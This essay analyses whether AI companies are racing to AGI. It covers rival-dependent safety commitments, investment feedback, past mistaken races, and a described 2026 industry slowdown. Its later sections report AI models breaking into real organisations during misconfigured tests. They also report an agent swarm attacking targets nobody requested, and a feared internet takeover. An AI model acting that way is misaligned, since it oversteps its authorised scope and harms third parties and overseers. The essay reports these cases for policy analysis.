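In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

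Suppose that Anthropic builds a model that it can't show to be safe. Under its policy, it promises to delay if it is far ahead. If there is strong evidence that every close competitor can show its own models to be safe, it also promises to delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers a close contest with a careless rival, which is the situation that people who worry about racing fear most. If such a rival catches up, Anthropic is no longer committed to delay, even though its model is exactly as dangerous as before.

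Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the risk other companies already create. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

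The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies only after another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but Anthropic's promise can lapse as soon as a rival gets close.

Both clauses are good evidence that rivals affect how much caution a company will promise. They are weaker evidence about behaviour, because a company may delay without having promised to. What companies did during the pauses of 2026 is a better guide to behaviour. A company that simply wanted revenue sooner would also welcome a clause that let it proceed and blame its competitors.

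The change in Anthropic's policy is also weak evidence that racing intensified in early 2026, because the policy already depended on what rivals did, though less obviously. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took significant responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

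### The five risky choices

Four of the five risky choices could make sense for a developer without rivals. The exception is refusing a joint limit, since such a limit requires at least two developers.

| Risky choice | Does it make sense without a rival? | What would separate rivalry from beliefs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | Yes, if the developer is impatient or thinks the risk is low | Whether tests get shorter when a rival is about to launch, for models that seem equally dangerous | Outside testing became shorter by 2025, but greater efficiency and impatience could also explain this |
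| Early use of models to automate AI research | Yes, since it could bring the benefits sooner and help safety research | Whether the developer holds back when its lead is secure | Anthropic promises to delay such models if it has a significant lead, but not if a careless rival is close |
| Weak security | Yes, since security is expensive and slows down work | Whether a developer postpones protections when a rival catches up | RAND's experts found security weak, which doesn't show why |
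| Secrecy about capabilities | Partly, to avoid regulation or keep dangerous knowledge from criminals | Whether the developer tells regulators in confidence what it hides from competitors | Anthropic's policy allows both commercial and safety reasons for withholding information |
| Refusal of joint limits | No, although a lone developer could oppose limits set by a government | Whether the developer rejects even a limit that verifiably binds everyone | Hassabis and Amodei have spoken favourably of a pause that every competitor joins |

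The evidence on early automation is the most useful because Anthropic's commitment changes with its lead while the danger of the model stays the same. The evidence on testing is much weaker. To improve it, researchers would need to know when a company planned to finish its tests, when it actually finished, and what it knew about its rivals' launches at the time.

Rivalry could make security better or worse. A developer in a hurry may put off expensive protections, but one that wants to keep its lead has a strong reason to stop competitors from stealing its models. Rivals also affect how much security is enough. In Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, developers under a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their models. Defences that are adequate under such a regime could be too weak in a race.

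Companies also keep secrets for several reasons. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and may remove passages to obey the law, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or protect people's privacy. Of these reasons, only protecting intellectual property is mainly about competitors. Outside reviewers who see a fuller version could count the removed passages by reason, which would give a rough idea of how much secrecy comes from rivalry.

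If a developer rejects a limit that would bind everyone and that inspectors could verify, it probably isn't acting out of fear of being overtaken, because the limit would hold its rivals back too. It is more likely to be impatient or to believe the risk is low. But a developer that expects to win might also reject the limit to keep its lead.

### Misconfigured tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Racing is one possible explanation. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices. Such a race might produce faulty tests.

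However, companies without rivals also make mistakes, especially with new kinds of test. A developer that thought its models were harmless might not check a test's setup carefully, even if it had plenty of time. The number of accidents also depends on the number of tests, so a company that tests its models thoroughly may have more of these accidents than one that hardly tests them. A company that discloses its accidents will also look worse than one that hides them.

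How strongly the accident suggests racing depends on how much more common such accidents are among companies that race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a racing company has a 30% chance of misconfiguring a test this badly in a given year and an unhurried company has a 20% chance. An observer who thought it 50% likely that the company was racing should then raise that estimate to 60%. If the chances were equal, the accident would not be evidence of racing. Internal messages would be much stronger evidence if they showed that staff had skipped a check to launch before a competitor.

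## How racing strengthens the beliefs behind it

The beliefs that start a race may change while it runs. Racing can bring AGI closer and give competitors reasons to promote the advantage of winning. It also makes many people's money and careers depend on that advantage being real.

### Spending that brings AGI closer

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres and chips (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In January 2026 they planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised their forecasts to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 (LaC News24, 2026, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

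More computing power generally makes AI more capable, so this spending probably brings AGI closer. If so, a developer is right to shorten its timeline in response, and racing has strengthened the belief that AGI is near by making it true.

How much racing shortens timelines depends on how much of the spending comes from rivalry, which company accounts don't show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI requires another $4 trillion of investment. At $730 billion a year, this takes 5.5 years. If a quarter of that spending is due to rivalry, the companies would take 7.3 years without it, so racing brings AGI forward by 1.8 years. If each year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guesses, the lost time alone would add almost two points of risk.

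Rivalry may explain less than a quarter of the spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. A company without rivals would also build data centres for paying customers. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence on Amazon's or Google's earnings calls, so their executives weren't using it to justify the spending to shareholders, whatever they believed privately.

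But companies can use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, so even ordinary commercial investment can shorten timelines. Investment also takes time to add computing power. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies that need money have a reason to say that AGI is near and will be very valuable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that claims about imminent AGI are central to these companies' sales pitch. It says the claims keep investors paying for the computing power that large models need, which benefits the few companies that already control most of that computing power.

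AI companies and investors make a similar pitch to governments. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." When OpenAI later advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

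People can gain from a belief and still hold it sincerely. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have been promoting an investment, or he may have invested according to his beliefs.

It is also hard to show that such talk changes minds. The official who heard Altman's pitch wasn't convinced. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior staff privately described every move on AI as an effort to keep China from winning, so some officials did hold the belief. But they could have formed it by watching the technology improve rather than by listening to lobbyists.

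People can also keep talking about a race after the beliefs behind it change. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." The administration still described itself as racing China, but its AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as getting the world to run on American technology. The government kept citing the race to oppose regulation while repeatedly loosening its chip export controls, which makes sense if selling chips abroad now counts as winning.

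Investors' willingness to fund the race has limits. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its results in October 2026, and Amazon's by about 7%, partly because of the companies' heavy spending. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. If raising money becomes harder, investors could slow the race before developers change their minds.

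There is less direct evidence about people who have committed their careers to AGI. A researcher who left a university for an AI company because AGI seemed close would have to admit a serious mistake if AGI turned out to be decades away. A company's staff may also become more confident on average even if no individual does, because people who stop believing in AGI are more likely to leave.

A survey that AI Now cites fits this explanation. In 2025, 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, while company leaders were predicting it within a few years. But people inside the companies may also have known more about what was coming.

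### Is the race a fiction?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual one, and warned about both. They thought the talk had some basis, because companies were already competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), claiming that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, which use China to justify it.

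AI Now also doubts that the technology can deliver what companies promise. It compares the enthusiasm for AGI to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US programme of the 1980s. That programme spent $1 billion on AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field, and failed to meet its goals.

This comparison has become less convincing. In 2025 AI Now called FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a very narrow test of ability. That criticism is still fair, but QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on the hardest problems rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The organisers had, however, corrected the problems between those dates. Rendall and colleagues, who also criticise racing, note that AI coding agents are already crucial to building AI. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover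 Institution, describes two real and "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

The critics say that the talk attracts the investment, so the size of the investment is a weak reply to them. Revenue is better evidence, since customers pay for what AI can do now. But neither revenue nor test scores show that the first company to reach AGI would keep its lead. The cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all growing quickly, which suggests that this market so far has room for several winners. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare add that rivals rapidly copy AI knowledge. The critics therefore have a much stronger case against the belief in a lasting lead than against the belief that AI is advancing quickly.

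### What China seems to believe

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that Washington believes the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent strategic advantage. There is little public evidence that China's leaders agree. In 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that the leadership hadn't made AGI a national goal and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent.

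The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, aims to spread its use throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison implies that the benefits of AI will be very large but not limited to whoever develops it first, since countries that adopted electricity late still benefited from it.

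The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power for a single AGI project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they are working with much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

This evidence has several weaknesses. ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's article, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Public plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme. China may also be holding back because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If they had more of both, they might race even if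 their beliefs about the value of winning stayed the same.

One side's belief can still start a race if China responds to American racing as Rendall and colleagues fear. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai just after the plan's release, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes how American racing could weaken caution in China.

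*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government might take dangerous risks because it wrongly believed it was in a race, just as American scientists wrongly believed they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. It cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated China's progress in AI. Even accurate news about a rival can support different policies. The Chinese company DeepSeek caused panic in the United States when it released its impressive R1 model in January 2025, but several analysts concluded that the US should restrict chip exports further instead of accelerating its own work.

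### A feedback example

Suppose we score the strength of developers' beliefs and the intensity of their racing from 0 to 1. In this invented example, racing rises by 0.6 for each unit that belief rises, and belief rises by 0.5 for each unit that racing rises.

Suppose developers conclude from new research that the prize is smaller, and belief falls by 0.2. Racing then falls by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Less racing means less spending and less hype, so belief falls by another 0.06, which lowers racing by a further 0.036. Each round is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 times as large as the one before, so racing eventually falls by 0.12/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.17, compared with the 0.12 that a forecaster who ignored the feedback would have predicted.

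Feedback amplifies increases in the same way, so a scare that raised belief by 0.2 would raise racing by 0.17, or by 0.30 if belief responded twice as strongly to racing. If the strengths of the two responses, belief to racing and racing to belief, multiplied to 1 or more, each round of feedback would be at least as large as the last, and a small scare could keep intensifying the race until developers ran out of money or chips.

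Whether the belief or the race came first doesn't determine what to do about either. Suppose two industries both respond as in this example. In one, developers started racing because an essay convinced them that AGI was near. In the other, companies started racing out of ordinary rivalry and came to believe in AGI while justifying the expense. An outside fall of 0.2 in belief would lower racing by 0.17 in both, so changing beliefs would be useful even in the second industry, where racing came first.

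Choosing whether to target racing or belief depends on how strongly each responds to the other and how hard each is to change from outside. In this example, an outside fall of 0.2 in racing, perhaps because of a new tax on computing power, eventually lowers racing by 0.29 and belief by 0.14. Persuasion would have to lower belief by 0.33 at the start to reduce racing as much. A government that found persuasion easy and taxes politically impossible might still choose persuasion, even if it knew that the race had come first.

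### Why racing may fall more slowly than it rose

The example assumes that racing falls as easily as it rises, but sunk commitments, meaning money a company has already spent or can't avoid spending, can keep it from falling. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, LaC News24 reports. They have to repay this debt even if their beliefs about AGI change.

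Companies can rationally continue projects that they would no longer start. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $2 billion to run, and its owner expects it to earn $15 billion. After building it, the owner learns that it will earn only $5 billion. The owner will still run it, because $5 billion is more than the remaining cost of $2 billion. Alphabet's servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and its data centres between seven and 40, so decisions based on today's beliefs could affect its computing power for a long time.

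In the feedback example, suppose racing still rises by 0.6 for each unit of belief but falls by only 0.2 in the first few years after belief weakens. A scare that directly raises belief by 0.2 still raises racing by 0.17. If the scare turns out to be false and its direct effect disappears, racing falls by only 0.04. Racing then stays 0.13 above its original level, which keeps belief 0.06 above its original level. This persistence doesn't require mutual fear between rivals.

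The effect could fade as contracts end and equipment wears out, unless companies sign new contracts. The commitments also constrain companies' spending more than their racing. Alphabet can't easily cancel a data centre, but it could use the chips to serve customers instead of training a more powerful model, and it could spend longer testing the models it already has.

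## Earlier races whose founding belief proved false

If racing is only a product of belief, it should fade once people learn that the belief is false. Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two "mistaken sprints" that test this. The United States hurried to build first an atomic bomb and later long-range missiles because it feared rivals that were actually far behind. It continued both programmes after discovering the mistake. Internet companies around 2000 also raced because of a mistaken belief, but new funding for their race almost disappeared within two years after the belief was refuted.

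### The German bomb

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would build one first. Germany never tried very hard to build one. Belfield and Ruhl write that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers.

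German physicists continued their research on a small scale. But they included the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg, and the Americans still feared they would succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, therefore ordered an intelligence operation, the Alsos mission, to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944, Alsos scientists found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

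The physicist Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, because he believed the Germans had given up on building one. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that this was evident by the end of 1944, so "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Preston (2017) thinks the Allies remained uncertain about the German project until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Even if he is right, the surrender removed any remaining doubt, but the Americans tested their first bomb ten weeks later and dropped two on Japan in August.

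The news about Germany did not spread freely at first. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. But everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, so ignorance can't explain why his colleagues stayed after that. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

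Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. In his view, all these scientists had a social conscience but were a minority, and the majority had no moral scruples about the work.

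Rotblat remembers Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat told this story some forty years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words, so it is weak evidence of official policy. If it is accurate, though, Groves had stopped thinking of the project mainly as a race against Germany months before anyone refuted the fear of a German bomb, and he may not have needed a new reason to continue.

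Not all of the work after 1944 counts as racing. Japan had no serious nuclear programme, so work aimed at defeating it had a military purpose but no competitor to beat. Curiosity and ambition don't require a competitor either. Only the motive concerning the Soviet Union resembles race intensity, and the Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war. It was also easier to continue because the government had already paid for the huge factories that produced the bomb's material.

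Belfield and Ruhl write that the scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. But Germany was not in fact racing to build one. The American project consumed 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944, and Soviet spies stole its secrets, so the Soviet Union got its own bomb sooner.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a missile able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soon afterwards it launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. The CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that judgement. Many American experts came to believe that the Soviets were ahead and might use their lead for blackmail or a surprise attack.

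The agencies never agreed on the size of the Soviet force. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts they had made a year earlier. The CIA had expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. By June 1961 the joint estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, and even this was "probably too high", according to a memo from that September in the State Department's records.

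Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, together with intercepted communications and reports from agents, soon settled the question. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the revised September estimate of 10 to 25 launchers.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
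| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

A later American intelligence estimate, also in the State Department's records, supported the revised forecast. It put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963.

Belfield and Ruhl use a more dramatic figure. They quote Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, as saying that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The published text doesn't support so exact a count. It allows that the Soviets could fire from only "a few launchers", but if they had 10 to 25, the Americans still led by between 1.6 and 4 to 1 rather than 10 to 1.

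Some senior officials learned this early. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, and his deputy looked through the satellite photographs themselves in January 1961 and found no launchers, and in February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. Belfield and Ruhl write that the government still kept the true state of the Soviet force secret for years, so much of the public debate continued without the best evidence.

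The Air Force saw the new evidence and still disagreed. It argued that the first Soviet ICBM had been available early and performed well, so the Soviets had probably deployed substantial numbers. This was a possible reading of incomplete intelligence, but the Air Force also operated America's land-based missiles and would have gained from a larger programme.

The United States kept building missiles after its leaders learned that it was ahead. By 1967 it had 1,054 land-based ICBMs, about 26 times as many as in 1961. Part of this growth may have been a response to later Soviet construction, so we can't tell from the total how many missiles were built because of the false belief.

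They had some reason not to. In September 1961 the agencies still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, so a long American pause might have made the gap real. That argument was weaker by March 1963. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reports no evidence that the Soviets were trying to outstrip or even match the United States in weapons for intercontinental attack, but adds that they were "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". The 1961 estimate had already predicted that the growing number of protected American missile sites would influence Soviet plans. American missiles may therefore have given the Soviets a reason to build more of their own, as the security dilemma would lead us to expect.

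The Soviets had also encouraged the original mistake. According to the 1961 estimate, their propaganda "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The CIA, which had its reputation to defend, denied that its own forecasts had caused the crisis. In a draft paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), it partly blamed the impression that Soviet rockets and satellites had made on officials and the public.

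Belfield and Ruhl think such mistakes are especially likely with AI because software is harder to inspect than missiles. Analysts could count launchers in satellite photos in 1961, but such photos can't show what an AI model can do. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and so lead others to spend heavily trying to copy something that doesn't exist.

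### Getting big fast

In the late 1990s many internet companies followed a strategy called "get big fast". They spent heavily on advertising and equipment to win customers before anyone else did, because they believed that the first company to dominate a market would have an advantage that could keep later ones out.

In *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) explain how the belief could spread with little evidence behind it. Venture capital funds could see what other funds were backing long before they could see whether those investments paid off. If several funds in a row backed companies that planned to grow quickly, the next fund might do the same, even if its own research suggested a smaller investment. Its decision then looked like further support for the strategy, although it only copied earlier ones. Economists call this a belief cascade,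 and it breaks easily because real results outweigh guesses about what other investors know.

Online shops did well in the Christmas season of 1998, but commentators judged them by customers and revenue, not profits. In the 1999 season revenue doubled or tripled again, yet few internet companies made a profit. The losses became harder to blame on start-up problems, and by early 2000 investors could see that the strategy was failing.

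The NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and lost 77% of its value by September 2002. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The number of internet companies going public dropped from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to zero in the last quarter of 2000.

Even this race continued for a few months after its founding belief proved false. In the second and third quarters of 2000, 27 internet companies backed by venture capital still went public, and venture funds raised another $16.5 billion. Goldfarb and his co-authors think the bad news took time to outweigh the earlier enthusiasm.

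When funding collapsed, it fell further than the evidence justified. In the researchers' model, fund managers learn that fast growth was a mistake and switch to smaller projects. But their investors can't see the switch, and they know that the managers share in profits but not losses, so they stop investing altogether and the market crashes instead of correcting itself. Many of the businesses were sounder than the crash suggested. Of 788 internet companies that the researchers followed, 48% were still operating in 2004, a survival rate similar to or better than that of firms in other young industries. Companies that had raised more private investment were no more likely to survive, as we would expect if getting big fast had not helped them.

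The refutation may not have been the only thing that ended the race. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research that links the fall in share prices to the expiry of agreements that had stopped insiders from selling. Those agreements expired at about the time the disappointing results arrived. Some money would probably have left the industry without the refutation, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of it would have left if investors had still expected the first company in each market to win.

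### Why funding stopped only for the internet companies

Different kinds of belief proved false in the three races. In 1945 and 1961, Americans learned that a rival was weaker than they had feared, and that fear was a higher-order belief, or close to one. Nobody had refuted the advantage belief that nuclear weapons would give their owner enormous military power, and the attacks on Japan seemed to confirm it. Internet investors, by contrast, learned that their advantage belief was wrong, because being first was worth much less than they had thought.

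This makes the weapons programmes poor evidence that racing persists after the beliefs behind it are gone, which is the third meaning of "independent". Somebody who thinks racing follows entirely from beliefs about timing and advantage could accept everything in all three cases. The governments kept building because they still valued what they were racing for, while the investors no longer did and so stopped. The weapons programmes do show that learning a rival is less of a threat than feared may not be enough to stop a project that began out of that fear.

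The people who learned the truth also differed in their power to act on it. An investor who lost faith in internet companies could stop funding them without persuading anyone else. The companies were losing money and needed more, so the loss of investment soon affected them. Rotblat could withdraw only his own labour, and he couldn't tell his colleagues why. The officials who could stop the bomb or the missiles had other uses for them, and neither programme had to make a profit.

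The internet race differed from the other two in both respects, so we can't tell from these cases which difference mattered more. Two other kinds of case would help. One is a government programme whose leaders stopped believing in the prize while its budget remained secure. If it continued at full speed, secure funding would be the better explanation for persistence. The other is a commercial race in which the feared competitor turned out to be weak but the prize still looked large. If investors kept paying, belief in the prize would seem to matter more than who controlled the money.

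### How far three cases can go

Three cases would be too few to estimate how often races continue after their founding belief proves false, even if the cases had been drawn at random. If two of the three continued, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such races that continue would run from 9% to 99%.

The two weapons programmes aren't a random sample. They are famous partly because they continued, and *Are you really in a race?*, a longer essay on the same two cases, presents them as cautionary tales. A programme that officials quietly cancelled after learning that their rival was far behind would be much harder to find in the history books. A selection of mistaken races also leaves out races in which the fear was justified, so governments can't use it to judge how often to doubt a warning. Belfield and Ruhl draw a modest lesson that holds despite these problems, which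 is that governments should gather better intelligence and assess it soberly before they sprint. They accept that some sprints are right.

Research on war covers far more cases, although it concerns the harm that races do rather than how long they last. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races make war more likely or merely occur between states that were likely to fight anyway. They usually take a large set of military disputes and compare how often those that followed an arms race became wars with how often the others did.

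Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 disputes with an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 without one. Critics objected that nobody could reproduce his measure of arms races, that it might count build-ups by only one side, and that he had split the world wars into many separate cases. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983 and found war in 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Susan Sample's larger 1997 study fell between the two, with war in 26% of disputes with an arms race and 8% of those without.

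Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to work out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. An invented example shows how it could be spurious. Suppose that arms races have no effect on whether disputes become wars, but that 24% of disputes between bitter enemies do, compared with 5% of disputes between other states. Suppose also that an arms race precedes 50 of 100 disputes between bitter enemies and 20 of 400 disputes between other states. War would then follow 19% of the disputes with an arms race and 7% of those without, a gap much like Sample's.

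The link between military build-ups and war also appears among states that already regard each other as rivals, so it doesn't exist only because rivals both arm and fight more than other states. In a newer set of 2,324 confrontations between such rivals, war followed 20 of the 95 that came after a build-up by both sides (21%) and 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). This gap is almost the same as in the older data, though the newer set's measure of build-ups is still provisional.

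But some rivals are much more hostile than others, and the most hostile may be the most likely both to arm and to fight. Nioutsikos therefore tracks how intense the rivalry between Greece and Turkey was at different times, instead of just classing them as rivals. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* finds that arms races are most likely when states have something important to compete for, such as territory, and are very uncertain about each other, for example because a new leader has just taken office. Both conditions could also lead to war without an arms race. And a government that already expects a war has a reason to arm for it, in which case the coming war explains the arms race. The comparison among rivals makes it more plausible that racing adds danger of its own, but it can't separate the effect of the weapons from that of the quarrel that led both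 sides to buy them.

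## The slowdown of 2026 as a test

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said that AI was advancing faster than before and that they wanted to build it more slowly. This was a rough natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but that changes a possible cause and lets them observe the effect. If believing that AGI is near is enough to make developers race, these companies should have sped up.

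### What each view predicts

Suppose developers come to think that very powerful AI is closer and that the prize for building it first is at least as large as before. If those two beliefs alone drive racing, then racing should intensify. We would expect companies to test for less time, hand research to their models sooner and resist limits more firmly.

The prediction changes if beliefs about danger matter too. In the RAND model, a developer that mainly fears catastrophe can become more careful as AGI gets nearer. Racing should then weaken among developers who have come to fear catastrophe more and continue among the rest.

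If competition constrains developers, a company that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals would take only the precautions that barely set it back, and would ask for a law that binds everybody. If racing and beliefs also reinforce each other, one company's restraint should spread, because its rivals would feel less pressure to race.

A company that was only slightly more worried than before might also take half-measures. The size and conditions of the pauses are therefore more informative than the fact that companies paused.

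### From the summer's incidents to the White House Accord

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to share. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what followed. Nine days later, Anthropic made its disclosure about three organisations, after its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs. Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a misconfigured test. Google disclosed on 18 September, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

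In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

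He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets evaluators check whether a company keeps its promises but doesn't slow it down.

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. Pressure came from inside the companies too. Employees issued an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives.

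In September OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

The US government refused to slow AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump saw AI as a contest with China and that he and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they built, but he also thought it was important to stay ahead of China.

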